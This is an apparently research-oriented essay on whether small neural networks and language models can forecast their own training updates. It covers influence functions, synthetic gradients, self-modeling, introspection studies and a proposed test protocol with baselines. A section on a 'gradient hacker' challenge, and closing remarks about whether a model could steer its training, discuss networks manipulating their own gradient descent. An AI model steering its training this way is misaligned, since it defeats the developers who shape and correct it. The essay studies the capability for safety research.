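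They tested this on a logistic regression that sorts pictures of clothing, where the loss has a single minimum and they could compute the effects very accurately. For each of 1,000 test pictures, they ranked 1,000 training pictures by influence and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is also 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Influence after one gradient step and influence after five steps gave almost the same ranking, with a tau of 0.957. The rankings from one gradient step and from the inverse-curvature formula were almost unrelated, with a tau of 0.043. These two methods disagreed about whether the training example helped or hurt on 48% of the training-test pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. A small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 gave similar taus of 0.970 and 0.058.

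This is the same effect as in the example with two groups of inputs, on a larger scale. The inverse curvature shrinks an example's effect in directions where many other examples counteract it and magnifies it where few do, while a single step makes neither adjustment. The two rankings differed less at the top. In the clothing experiment, the top 5% of examples by one measure included 38% of the top 5% by the other, compared with about 5% by chance.

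The ranking of examples also depends on which behaviour is measured. After the same gradient step, the ranking by effect on the loss and the ranking by effect on the correct label's logit had a tau of 0.408. The loss also depends on the logits of the wrong labels, which the step changes as well. Li and colleagues found that neither measure is better for every purpose. They mislabelled 20% of the training images for another network and tried to find them by their influence on correctly labelled images, a test on which random guessing scores about 0.2. Switching from loss to logit raised the score from 0.35 to 0.60 for a method that adds up gradient overlaps over the course of training, but lowered it from 0.54 to 0.42 for an inverse-curvature method. In their tests on fine-tuned language models, the best measure also depended on the method and the task.

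An experimenter should therefore score a self-forecast of one gradient step against the measured effect of that step, not against an influence function. By Li and colleagues' figures, even a network that predicted every one-step effect perfectly would score near chance against an influence function.

If the forecast is about finished training, the experimenter should score it against retraining, which is practical with small networks. The forecaster's input should specify whether retraining starts from the original weights or the current ones, and how long it lasts. If it starts from the current weights, the experimenter should run it both with and without the example and score the forecast against the difference, to exclude changes that further training would cause anyway. Repeating the runs several times with different random data orderings would show how much of the measured effect is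 noise.

An influence function is still useful as a baseline for self-forecasts. An outsider can compute it from the weights and the training data, so a self-forecast that is no more accurate is weak evidence that a network can predict its own updates. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is a poor target for a self-forecast because no ordinary training process holds a model's other predictions in place while the model unlearns one example.

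## Networks trained to predict their own gradients or internal states

Researchers have built systems that predict properties of a network, including the gradient at one of its layers, its hidden activations, and the effect of switching off some of its parts. These predictions are close to self-forecasts, but most of the experiments had other aims, such as faster training or simpler networks. The systems differ in what the predictor can see and in whether it is part of the network it describes.

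### Synthetic gradients

In ordinary training, a layer can't update until the later layers have produced an output and the error has travelled back through them. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2016), in *Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients*, avoided the wait by attaching a small side module to the layer. The module takes the layer's activations $h$ and predicts $\delta$, the slope of the loss with respect to each of them. The layer then updates its weights $\theta$ immediately, using the prediction $\hat\delta$ in place of the true value:

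$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, \hat\delta\, \frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta}$$

When the true $\delta$ arrives, the module takes its own gradient step to reduce the squared error $\lVert \hat\delta - \delta \rVert^2$. The prediction $\hat\delta$ is called a synthetic gradient.

The two-weight network shows what such a module has to learn. Its hidden value is $h = w x$ and its output is $a h$, so with squared error the slope of the loss with respect to $h$ is

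$$\delta = a\,(a h - y) = a^2 h - a\,y$$

A module that receives $h$ and the label $y$ can predict this gradient exactly by multiplying them by $a^2$ and $-a$ and adding the results. It has no access to $a$, so it learns the multipliers by fitting past gradients and must keep adjusting them as $a$ changes. The module therefore learns information about $a$, one of the network's weights. The multiplier $a^2$ is also the part of the tangent kernel that comes from training $w$.

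Jaderberg and colleagues put a module after every hidden layer of networks that classify handwritten digits. Only the top module learned from true gradients. The others learned from predictions made higher up and passed back through one layer. These are the error rates on test images, in per cent:

| Layers | Hidden layers untrained | Backpropagation | Synthetic gradients, no label | Synthetic gradients, with label |
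|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.3 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 16.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 21.4 | 1.8 | 4.3 | 1.6 |

The modules worked about as well as backpropagation when they received the label as an extra input. Without the label, they did well in shallow networks but worse in deeper ones. Replacing the modules with a running average of past gradients gave error rates of 9.1% to 19.0%, hardly better than leaving the hidden layers untrained. The modules must therefore have been using the current activations.

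The label-free modules could work because they had fitted the gradients of earlier labelled examples with similar activations, and those gradients don't average out to zero while the later layers still assign the wrong probabilities. If the network's own predicted probabilities were the only evidence about the label, the expected gradient would be zero. On this account, the label-free signal should fade as the network becomes calibrated, which fits the researchers' observation that the label-free networks underfitted their training data. The researchers themselves suggest that the networks underfitted because the module has to model an average over possible labels, which is harder than modelling the gradient for a known one.

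Jaderberg and colleagues compared label-free synthetic gradients with true ones and found that the cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles) was only very slightly positive on average. The classifiers still trained well. Successful training is therefore weak evidence that the predicted gradients are accurate, so a test of self-forecasting has to score the forecasts directly.

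A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and passes a hidden state from each step to the next. Training usually cuts the sequence into short pieces and ignores each piece's effect on later losses. In one set of experiments, Jaderberg and colleagues used the network's own output to help predict the gradient from those later losses. This prediction is called a synthetic gradient. They then added another output to predict what the synthetic gradient would be several steps later.

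A network trained on three-step pieces of a task that required copying a sequence several times could handle sequences of only 5 steps. With synthetic gradients it handled 33, and with the additional prediction it handled 59. This is probably the closest published case to a network with a forecast head. But the target was a gradient with respect to the hidden state, not the effect of an update on other inputs. The results also measure how well the network did the task rather than how accurate its predictions were.

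### Convergence and changed layers

A synthetic gradient module learns at the same time as the network it trains, so each has to adapt to the other as it changes. Czarnecki, Świrszcz and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Synthetic Gradients and Decoupled Neural Interfaces*, studied when the two converge to the right solution. They mostly used linear modules, which predict the gradient as $hA + yB + C$, where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are learned.

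For linear regression with such a module between the output and the loss, they proved that training can reach the best solution if the main model's learning rate is small enough and the module's learning rate is set at each step by a line search, which tries different step sizes and keeps the best. Their proof shows that the sum of the network's error and the module's error falls at every step. For a deep linear network with a module between two hidden layers, they proved that some choice of learning rates makes training converge to a point where the true gradient is zero. This guarantee is weaker because the learning rates have to be specially chosen, not merely small.

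The proof for deep linear networks requires the prediction error, once passed back to the weights, to stay below a fixed fraction of the true gradient. The error therefore has to shrink near a solution, where the true gradient approaches zero. A linear module can meet this requirement with squared-error loss because the gradient is linear in $h$ and $y$. With log loss, the gradient contains a sigmoid, and the linear modules failed to reach the right solution on logistic regression with cleanly separated classes. The researchers recommend putting a sigmoid inside the module for log loss.

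An inadequate module can also stop training too early. Czarnecki and colleagues give the example of a model $ax + b$ trained with absolute error, where the correct answer is 0 at the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2. The module can only predict the same number for every input. At $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the true slopes of the loss with respect to the model's output are −1, −1, 1 and 1, so the best single prediction is their average, zero. The model then stops learning with a total loss of 6, because the prediction is right on average but doesn't show how to change $a$.

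Gradient-predicting modules changed the networks' internal representations even when accuracy was unaffected. Czarnecki and colleagues trained digit classifiers with 20 hidden layers and measured how similarly each layer represented different images. With backpropagation, the pattern of similarities after nine layers was nearly the same as in the last layer. With one module in the middle, the layers below it represented images noticeably differently. With modules between every pair of adjacent layers, each layer contributed a small part of the solution, and the pattern kept changing through to the last layer. The layers below the single module were still useful, since a linear classifier could label every training image correctly from the second hidden layer onwards.

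These differences arose because the predictions replaced the gradients. A forecast head that only outputs a number won't necessarily have the same effect, though it can still change the network in other ways.

### Guessing a gradient without the label

In *How to Guess a Gradient*, Singhal, Cheung and colleagues (2023) measured how much a forecaster can learn about a gradient from the network alone, before anyone has computed a loss. They worked out which directions the gradient could take and picked among them at random, without training a predictor.

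The largest restriction on the gradient comes from the structure of a layer. The slope for each weight is its input activation times the slope for the unit it feeds. A layer that connects 1,024 units to 1,024 others has over a million weights, but a predictor given the input activations only has to guess the 1,024 slopes at the layer's outputs. If the layer has ReLUs, the slope is zero for every unit that is off, typically about half of them at the start of training. The next layer's weights restrict the slopes further, because the gradient passes back through them.

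On a six-layer network of this width, trained on small colour photographs, the average cosine similarities to the true gradient were:

| Method of guessing | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Random direction for all the weights | 0.0003 |
| Random slopes at each layer's outputs | 0.016 |
| Random mixtures of the current activations | 0.025 |
| Random slopes passed back through the next layer's weights | 0.030 |

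The best of these is about a hundred times better than a random direction but still almost at right angles to the gradient. One step in the guessed direction reduced the loss about 0.2% as much as a step along the true gradient did.

The guesses also don't specify whether to move forward or backward along the chosen direction. Singhal and colleagues measured the slope of the loss along that direction, then used it to scale the guess and reverse it if necessary. This measurement uses the label, though it adds only one number per guess. So the architecture and activations restrict the update to a small set of directions, but choosing the sign still requires the label. This matches the result for a single logit, where a model without the label could forecast the size of an update better than its direction.

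Using guesses for training can make the gradient easier to guess. In one variant, the researchers gave the last layer its true error and used random positive numbers for the guesses elsewhere. The cosine similarity rose as high as 0.6 during training. They hypothesize that similar guesses make the weight matrices simpler, which makes later guesses even more alike. The network classified over 95% of its training images correctly but only 33% of the test images. A forecast score could therefore rise because the network got worse rather than because the forecaster improved.

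(Among the separate models that forecast future weights, a newer one called NiNo also takes account of how the neurons connect, as *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes. According to *GradReason*, its creators report that it speeds up Adam by up to 50%.)

### Networks that read and change their own weights

A network that reads all its weights at once needs at least one input connection per weight. *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight-Change Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 1993) describes a recurrent network that avoids this by reading its weights one at a time. Each connection has a binary address. A group of units outputs an address, and on the next step a dedicated input unit receives that connection's current weight. Ten address units are enough for a network with 1,000 connections.

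Other input units receive the network's errors. A second group of address units selects a weight to change, and another output unit sets the amount to add to it. The network can therefore change any of its weights while running, including those that control how it reads and changes weights. Gradient descent trains only the starting weights, to reduce total error over the whole sequence.

In principle, this network has the access a network needs to forecast its own updates. Given enough time and storage, it could read its errors and weights and compute a gradient step from them. But Schmidhuber presented the design as a thought experiment and reported no tests of it. He also warned that training would probably get stuck in poor solutions and would require a lot of computing resources. The algorithm has to track how every starting weight affects every later weight, which for 1,000 connections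 means a million numbers.

Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022) built and tested a more practical successor in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*. For each input, a weight matrix produces an output, two lists of numbers called a key and a query, and a learning rate. It then updates itself with the delta rule, also called the Widrow-Hoff update, using the key as the training input and its own response to the query as the correct answer. In effect, the matrix takes a gradient step on a linear model but generates its own training example and learning rate. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023), which replaces attention in a transformer with this layer, explains that the starting matrix is the layer's only trainable part.

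Irie and colleagues found that their network was competitive at learning new categories from a few examples and at playing several computer-generated games. This is good evidence that a network can learn useful rules for changing itself. But neither design predicts anything about its own training. A network that writes its own update does not have to forecast it, and the network does not control the ordinary gradient steps on its starting weights.

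### Activations that equal the gradient

In a stricter proposal, *Challenge*, Larsen and Kwa (2023) asked readers to construct a gradient hacker, or prove that none exists, for a network that takes its own weights as input. One condition is that some set of activations, averaged over the training data, must equal the gradient of the loss. In a one-weight model, a hidden unit equal to the residual times the input on every example would satisfy this condition.

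Such a unit needs the correct answers. The network in the challenge doesn't receive them as input, so it would have to store them in its weights. In reply to one proposed solution, Larsen pointed out that if the stored answers connect to the output, the network will learn to output them. It would then get every example right instead of staying at the worse solution that the challenge requires.

The first objection in the comments was that the condition is too easy to meet. John Wentworth suggested adding a layer that computes the gradient and connects to nothing else. Larsen felt this was cheating and changed the rules to require a connection to the output. Another commenter noted that an unconnected layer's weights could change without affecting the loss, so training would not restore them to the required values. Wentworth replied that they could be fixed in advance. A network can therefore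 contain its gradient without using it. That is acceptable in a self-forecasting test, which only measures whether the network can produce the forecast.

Stephen Fowler objected that the challenge requires too much. He expected a real gradient hacker to have only clues about its weights, perhaps a short summary of how it behaves on various inputs. The two-weight network supports his objection, since it needs only its outputs and a single number about its inner weights to forecast its own updates. Larsen and Kwa themselves called the condition "a bit strict" and left open whether the gradient might appear in other forms.

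### Predicting hidden activations

A network can also learn to predict its present state. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, added outputs to image and text classifiers that predicted the activations of one or more of their own hidden layers. The training loss was

$$w_c\, L_c + \frac{w_s}{n}\, \lVert \hat a - a \rVert^2$$

where $L_c$ is the classification loss, $a$ is the list of $n$ activations and $\hat a$ is the network's prediction of them. The auxiliary weight $w_s$ sets how much the prediction task counts. Both $a$ and $\hat a$ depend on the network's weights, so training can reduce the error by improving the prediction or by making the activations easier to predict.

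For handwritten digits, the researchers used networks with one hidden layer of 64, 128, 256 or 512 units. They trained each size without the prediction task and with it at auxiliary weights of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50. They ran every version ten times, with 50 passes through the data each time. They then removed the extra outputs and measured the network's complexity using the spread of the weights in the final layer and the real log canonical threshold, an estimate of how many dimensions the model effectively uses.

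Both measures were lower in networks that predicted themselves, and they usually fell further as the auxiliary weight rose. Accuracy hardly changed in most versions, but the networks with 64 and 128 hidden units failed to learn the digits properly at auxiliary weights of 20 and 50, probably because the prediction task outweighed the main one. Their complexity estimates were unusable because training had not reached a minimum.

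The effect also appeared in a larger image classifier, with auxiliary weights of 0.5 to 2, and in a network that sorted film reviews, with weights of 100 or 500. A safe setting for one network may therefore be far too high for another.

In the digit networks, the final layer receives the hidden activations as input, so it could predict them by copying, without any information about how the network produces them. While the final layer is still learning to copy, smaller and more regular activations also reduce the error, which could explain much of the simplification. The baseline networks had no second task, so it's unclear whether predicting some other list of numbers would have had the same effect. Premakumar and colleagues suggest that self-predicting networks should also be easier for others to predict. If so, a forecast head could improve an outside predictor's score as well as the network's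 own.

### Predicting the effect of disabling parts

Copying isn't enough to predict what would happen if the network were changed. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) tested such predictions under the name Self-Interventional Learning. The main experiments used an artificial 24-part circuit, built so that the experimenter knew what each part did. A predictor observed the effects of switching off each part alone and of switching off some of the 276 possible pairs. It then predicted the effects of switching off pairs it hadn't observed.

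Across 30 versions of the circuit, increasing the number of observed pairs from 4 to 56 reduced the average error from 0.0335 to 0.0148 and raised the rank correlation between predicted and true effects from 0.63 to 0.88. In another experiment with 30 versions, Tomaszewski kept the same observations but shuffled which outcome went with which pair. The error was 0.0138 with the correct matching and 0.0740 with the shuffled one, so the predictor had learned about the particular circuit and not just the usual range of effects.

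However, the predictor was a set of decision trees separate from the circuit, and the circuit stayed fixed while the trees learned. Anyone with the same records could have fitted the same trees and made the same predictions, so in a self-forecasting test the trees count as an outside predictor.

Tomaszewski then used the predictions to choose the least harmful of six pairs to switch off. On a scale from 0 (the best choice) to 1 (the worst), the predictor averaged 0.261 and random choice averaged 0.383. A simple memory policy, which added the recorded effects of a pair's two parts, averaged 0.286. The difference between the predictor and the memory policy was not statistically significant ($p = 0.24$).

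The averages hide a large difference between types of decision. In some pairs, either part can do the job alone, so switching off one does little harm but switching off both does a lot. Adding the separate effects therefore underestimates the harm of switching off both. On decisions that involved such pairs, the predictor scored 0.012 and the memory policy 0.329. On ordinary pairs the order reversed, with 0.211 for the predictor and 0.006 for the memory policy. The average score on a self-forecasting test could hide a similar difference. If a first-order forecast is nearly exact on most of the test's examples, a network that has learned something subtler about itself may score no better on average.

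The procedure is worth reusing because the predictor had to commit to its answers before anyone ran the interventions. The intervention could be a gradient step instead of switching off part of the network.

### When the forecast shares weights with the network

Training a forecast head inside the network can change the update the head is supposed to forecast, a problem that a separate predictor doesn't have. For example, suppose a model with one weight outputs $w = 2$, the correct answer is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The residual is 1, so a step on the main loss changes $w$ by −0.1.

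Now add a head that forecasts the change in $w$ as $0.1 \times w$. Its forecast is +0.2, which is too high by 0.3. To train it towards the true value of −0.1, we add half the squared forecast error to the loss and keep the multiplier of 0.1 fixed. The forecast depends on $w$, so the new term has a slope of $0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.03$ with respect to $w$. The whole step is then

$$\Delta w = -0.1 \times (1 + 0.03) = -0.103$$

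The head learned from a target of −0.1, but the weight moved by −0.103. If the gradient also passes through the target, which depends on $w$ too, the change is −0.106.

The extra movement disappears when the forecast is exactly right, because there is no forecast error to reduce. But this head can't be right in general, so its loss keeps affecting the weight. If the target is recalculated at every step and treated as a constant, $w$ settles at about 0.990 instead of 1. With the forecast loss multiplied by 50, the highest auxiliary weight in the digit experiments of Premakumar and colleagues, the first step changes $w$ by −0.25 and training settles at 0.75, where the model's answer stays wrong because this reduces its forecast error.

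Czarnecki and colleagues tried something similar with synthetic gradients. They trained both the main network and the module that predicts its gradients to reduce the module's prediction error, so that the gradients would become more predictable. This greatly stabilised training in their experiments. On simple classification problems, the main network could even learn the task from the prediction error alone, without using the predicted gradients. In Jaderberg and colleagues' recurrent networks, the same method made little difference overall and occasionally made training less stable. Training a language model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour.

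The most thorough remedy is a separate head that shares no weights with the network and doesn't read its activations. In the example, the head would have its own weight, and training the head would leave the change in $w$ at −0.1. But the head can learn about the network only from the targets it receives, so it is hardly different from an outside predictor.

Blocking the gradient is less drastic. The head reads the network's activations, but backpropagation treats them as constants, so the forecast error changes only the head, and the weight in the example again moves by −0.1. This was the standard arrangement in the synthetic gradient experiments on networks without recurrence. However, the network isn't trained to represent the information the head needs, so a poor forecast may only mean that the information was hard to read. Many training programs also limit the total length of the gradient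 to prevent instability. If that total includes the head's gradient, a large forecast error will shorten the main step despite the block.

An experimenter can instead leave the weights shared and score the forecast against a step on the main loss alone, taken on a copy of the network. The correct forecast in the example is then −0.1, although the network itself goes on to move by −0.103. (To forecast the whole step, the target has to include the effect of training towards it, which here gives about −0.10303.)

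Scoring the head's forecast against the main-loss step defines what the head must predict, but training the head can still reshape the rest of the network over many steps. To measure this effect, the experimenter can train a second network from the same starting weights without the forecast loss and compare the two on the main task. Blocking the head's gradients from the rest of the network is simpler for a first experiment. Letting them through makes more sense if the question is whether a network can learn to represent facts about itself that it would otherwise leave out.

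## Testing for self-knowledge rather than general arithmetic

The update rule is the same for every network of a given design, so a forecast head that has learned it can score well without using information specific to its own network. The residual, the learning rate and the two inputs are often enough to predict the direction of the change and much of its size. A test of self-knowledge needs cases where these are all equal but the correct forecasts still differ.

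### Two networks with equal outputs and different updates

The two-weight network, which outputs $a\,w\,x$, provides such cases. Suppose one network has $a = 1$ and $w = 1$, and another has $a = 2$ and $w = 0.5$. The product $a\,w$ is 1 in both, so both return every input unchanged. Each network then trains for one step on the input 1, with a correct answer of 0 and a learning rate of 0.1. The residual is 1 for both.

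In the network with equal weights, the output drops from 1 to 0.81, as in the earlier example. In the other network, $a$ falls to 1.95 and $w$ falls to 0.3, so the output drops to 0.585. The second drop is more than twice as large because the tangent kernel on this example, $a^2 + w^2$, is 4.25 in the second network and 2 in the first.

No record of ordinary outputs, however long, can distinguish these networks. A forecaster with access only to outputs must make the same forecast for both, and if the networks are equally likely, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 0.6975, halfway between the true values. But the hidden value $w x$ on the training input is 1 in one network and 0.5 in the other, so a forecaster with access to it can recover both weights.

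| What the forecaster sees besides the example, label and learning rate | Best forecast, $a = 1$, $w = 1$ | Best forecast, $a = 2$, $w = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on any number of inputs | 0.6975 | 0.6975 |
| Outputs and the hidden value | 0.81 | 0.585 |
| Both weights | 0.81 | 0.585 |
| Outputs and the result of one earlier trial step | 0.81 | 0.585 |

The last row can mislead an experimenter, because a predictor trained on past updates of a single frozen network can learn that network's kernel $K$ without access to its internals. For example, if a trial step changes the output by −0.19, anyone can solve $-0.1K + 0.01 = -0.19$ and find that $K$ is 2.

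*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes policy introspection, in which a model computes something about its own input-output behaviour, from mechanistic introspection, in which the answer also depends on the model's parameters. The two networks have the same behaviour but different parameters, so forecasting their updates requires mechanistic introspection. Naphade and colleagues tested only policy introspection and left mechanistic introspection for future research.

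Larger networks also have such twins. In a ReLU network, an experimenter can multiply all the weights (and any bias) going into a hidden unit by a positive number and divide the weights coming out by the same number. The outputs stay the same for every input, but the updates generally change. Scaling by a power of two avoids rounding errors, so the outputs agree to the last digit.

### A protocol

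The following procedure is a construction from parts that other researchers have used separately:

1. Train a network on its main task, save copies at several points during training, and freeze them.
2. Make many versions of each copy by rescaling its hidden units at random, by factors between 1/2 and 2. Set aside some versions and some examples for the final test.
3. Train one forecast head on updates of the remaining versions. The head reads the hidden activations and outputs on both inputs, the label and the learning rate. Only the head's weights change.
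4. Attach the head to a version it hasn't seen. Choose a held-out example, a label, a learning rate and a probe input, which is the input at which to measure the effect.
5. Run the head and store its forecast.
6. Copy the network and apply one gradient step on the main loss to the copy.
7. Measure the copy's output at the probe input and subtract the original output.
8. Discard the copy, return to the frozen weights, and repeat with the next held-out case.

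Testing the head on unseen versions of the network stops it from relying on a kernel it memorised during training. The experimenter should choose some labels that differ from the network's answer, because late in training the residuals on correctly labelled examples are close to zero, so there is little change to forecast.

*Training, learning and inference* (2026) describes an experiment that resembles the middle steps. The researchers forecast the outputs of nanoGPT, a small open-source language model, across twelve training runs. They made each forecast after computing the update but before measuring the new outputs, and kept separate runs for confirmation. But their formula took the finished update as an input, whereas a self-forecaster has to work from the example.

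Copies are saved at several points because of a result in *Model of Models* (2026), which reports an attempt to train a small transformer with predicted gradients. The cosine similarity between predicted and true gradients was about 0.99 at the start of training and fell to between 0.2 and 0.5 once the loss had converged. A head tested only on a finished network might therefore look worse than one tested on a network that had barely started to learn, for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge.

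### The skill score and its baselines

A skill score compares the forecast's squared error with that of a simpler forecast, the baseline, over the same cases:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\sum (\text{forecast} - \text{true change})^2}{\sum (\text{baseline} - \text{true change})^2}$$

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one as accurate as the baseline has a skill of 0, and a less accurate one has a negative skill. Correlation would be a poor substitute because it ignores the scale of the predicted changes. A head that always predicts half the true change has a correlation of 1, but its skill over a forecast of no change is 0.75.

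The choice of baseline matters more than the formula. Suppose we test both of the networks above with correct answers of 0 and 2, which makes four cases. The true changes in output are −0.19 and +0.21 for the network with equal weights, and −0.415 and +0.435 for the other. These are the scores of four simple forecasts:

| Forecast | Mean squared error | Skill over average change | Skill over first-order, average kernel |
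|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.1104 | −0.001 | −7.7 |
| Average change (+0.01) | 0.1103 | 0 | −7.6 |
| First-order, average kernel (3.125) | 0.0128 | 0.88 | 0 |
| First-order, network's own kernel | 0.0001 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

The first-order forecast with the average kernel treats the two networks as identical, so its skill of 0.88 over the average change comes entirely from general arithmetic. A head's score is evidence of self-knowledge only if it beats this forecast. The experimenter should calculate the average kernel and the average change from the training cases, to keep the test cases out of the baseline.

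An outsider who has the network's weights can compute the first-order forecast in the last row. It is useful as a ceiling but harsh as a baseline. A head whose every forecast is off by 0.02 has a skill of 0.97 relative to the average kernel but −3 relative to the first-order forecast.

### Self-prediction and cross-prediction in language models

Researchers studying introspection in language models have faced the same ambiguity. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) addressed it by testing whether a model could predict its own answers better than a second model trained on those answers. Both models had to predict a property of the first model's answer, such as whether the first model would continue a number sequence with an even number, and they could not write out any reasoning.

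They fine-tuned each model on 30,000 of these questions about itself, then fine-tuned other models on the same number of questions about it. They trained on six datasets and tested on six others. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. Because each model predicted itself better than the other did, the advantage can't come from one model simply being better at the task. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points when predicting itself.

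Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from another model, with no questions about GPT-4o itself in the training data. On held-out prompts where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the predictions had come from memorised facts about itself, they should have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

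The fine-tuning may only have taught the models to ignore the hypothetical wording. In the comments on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a post about the paper, a sceptic argued that a model asked for the third letter of its hypothetical answer could just answer the question internally and take the third letter. Its prediction would then naturally match its own answer more often than another model's prediction would. Members of the research team replied that they were claiming nothing more sophisticated than this self-simulation, and that it could still give a model true information about itself. This seems a fair defence of their definition, but it means the result is little evidence of knowledge beyond the model's ordinary ability to produce answers.

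Similarity between models is a more serious problem. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) compared the probabilities that 21 models gave to words and sentences with the models' answers to direct questions about the same words and sentences. A model's answers tended to match the probabilities of similar models, including near-copies that differed only in their random starting weights. Once the researchers controlled for similarity, a model had no advantage in predicting itself. Song and colleagues suggest that Binder and colleagues' result may partly reflect how different GPT-4o and Llama are. But the two results conflict less than they appear, because Song and colleagues tested models without fine-tuning, and Binder and colleagues had also found such models to be poor at self-prediction.

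*Strangers to Themselves* asked models to predict their own behaviour on test items they could see, then asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". The average correlation with the truth was 0.24 for the question about themselves and 0.28 for the general question. The general question is the language-model equivalent of the average kernel, and the models' predictions about themselves did no better than that baseline. When a target model and a separate model both read the target's past results, the separate model also predicted the target's behaviour better, at 0.28 against 0.19.

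Other experiments do find an advantage. Naphade and colleagues found that, without fine-tuning, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them across several tasks ($p = 0.021$), though the study didn't control for similarity as Song, Mahowald and Hu did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its answers help predict its behaviour more than explanations from models in other families do, even when those models are stronger. *The Quine Test* (2026) found almost no benefit from self-authorship in a more closely matched comparison, where descriptions that models wrote from their own observed answers scored only 0.006 higher than an observer's. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the overall evidence mixed, which seems right.

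The positive result most relevant to small networks concerns models' descriptions of internal features. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe what the internal features of a fixed target, Llama-3.1-8B, respond to. Each model received the feature itself as an input. A copy of the target scored 76.2 out of 100, the closely related Llama-3-8B 77.0, and the unrelated Qwen3-8B 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 when the researchers first trained a mapping from the target's activations to its own. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from receiving activations in a familiar format. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the earlier dispute similarly. It attributes the self-advantage to a model's access to its own learned abstractions,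 but does not consider it proof that models are explicitly aware of their own processing.

### An outside predictor for a small network

The small-network counterpart of the cross-trained model is a head attached to a second network of the same design. This cross-prediction head and the self-prediction head train on the same updates of the target network. The self-prediction head reads the target's activations, while the cross-prediction head reads the second network's activations on the same inputs. Both also receive the target's outputs, the label and the learning rate, so any difference in how well they predict should come from the activations.

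The rescaled versions solve the similarity problem in a way that isn't possible with separately trained language models. If the second network is another version of the target, it has the same outputs but different internal scaling. The experimenter picks the two scalings independently, so the second network's activations contain no information about the target's scaling. If the self-prediction head is still more accurate, closer similarity in behaviour can't be the reason, because both networks behave identically.

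The same versions can also be used to run an equivalent of Binder and colleagues' behaviour-change experiment. The experimenter trains a head on updates of the network with both weights at 1, then changes the weights to $a = 2$ and $w = 0.5$ without retraining the head. If the head memorised the kernel, it will still forecast 0.81. A head that reads the hidden value has the information to forecast 0.585, but it needs training on a range of scalings to learn how to use it. The experiment should also include the mirror image, $a = 0.5$ and $w = 2$, where the output also drops to 0.585 although the hidden value is 2 instead of 0.5. A head that had learned only that smaller hidden values mean larger changes would get this case wrong.

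Another outside predictor should receive the target's own activations. For a frozen network, this predictor ought to do exactly as well as the head, because a head that shares no trainable weights with the network is itself a small separate network that reads its activations. The protocol can therefore show that a forecast uses internal information that behaviour doesn't reveal, but not that the network has a special way of using that information.

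To test that further claim, the experimenter could send the question through the network's own layers and train them to answer it, which is closer to what Binder and colleagues did. The experimenter would then have to keep recomputing the true effects. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything a third party could do with the same amount of computation or less. They compare weaker standards to a person learning that they have a fever by reading a thermometer, which anyone else could also read. An outsider with the weights can always copy the network and take the gradient step, which takes a forward pass, a backward pass and another forward pass. To meet the standard, the network would have to produce its forecast with less computation than that.

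Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that private information isn't enough for introspection, and that a model must also represent its own states as states. A model could report tampering without any such representation, by following a simple rule that checks whether an activation exceeds some threshold. A head that computes $a^2 + w^2$ from a hidden value would fail this standard too. The standard matters less than accuracy for whether a model could steer its training, since an accurate forecast would be useful however the model produced it.

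### What different results would mean

Before running the comparison, the experimenter should measure how far knowledge of the particular network could improve the forecast. In the four cases above, the first-order forecast with the average kernel has about 12% of the squared error of the average-change forecast, and most of that remaining error can be removed only by knowing the particular network. *Strangers to Themselves* makes a similar estimate for language models. It finds that the model-specific share of reliably measurable behaviour ranges from about 4% on tests of capability, where a null result would mean little, to 97% on some agentic tasks.

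In small networks, this share depends largely on width. The kernel is a sum over hidden units, so random rescalings tend to cancel out. Going from one hidden unit to a hundred comparable ones reduces the kernel's relative spread across versions about tenfold. The self-prediction head's advantage should shrink accordingly. Without rescaling, it should also shrink as networks approach the fixed-kernel regime. If the advantage stays large in very wide networks, the likely cause is a mistake, such as including the same version in both the training and test sets.

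Changing the learning rate tests arithmetic more than self-knowledge. At a learning rate of 0.4, the two networks' new outputs are 0.36 and −0.54, while the first-order forecasts from their own weights are 0.2 and −0.7. Both forecasts are too low by 0.16 because the correction in the two-weight network depends only on its outputs. So a head that makes the same errors on both networks is probably missing part of the formula, while one whose errors differ between them is missing information about the weights. In a ReLU network, large steps also switch units on and off, and forecasting these switches requires more detailed knowledge of the weights.

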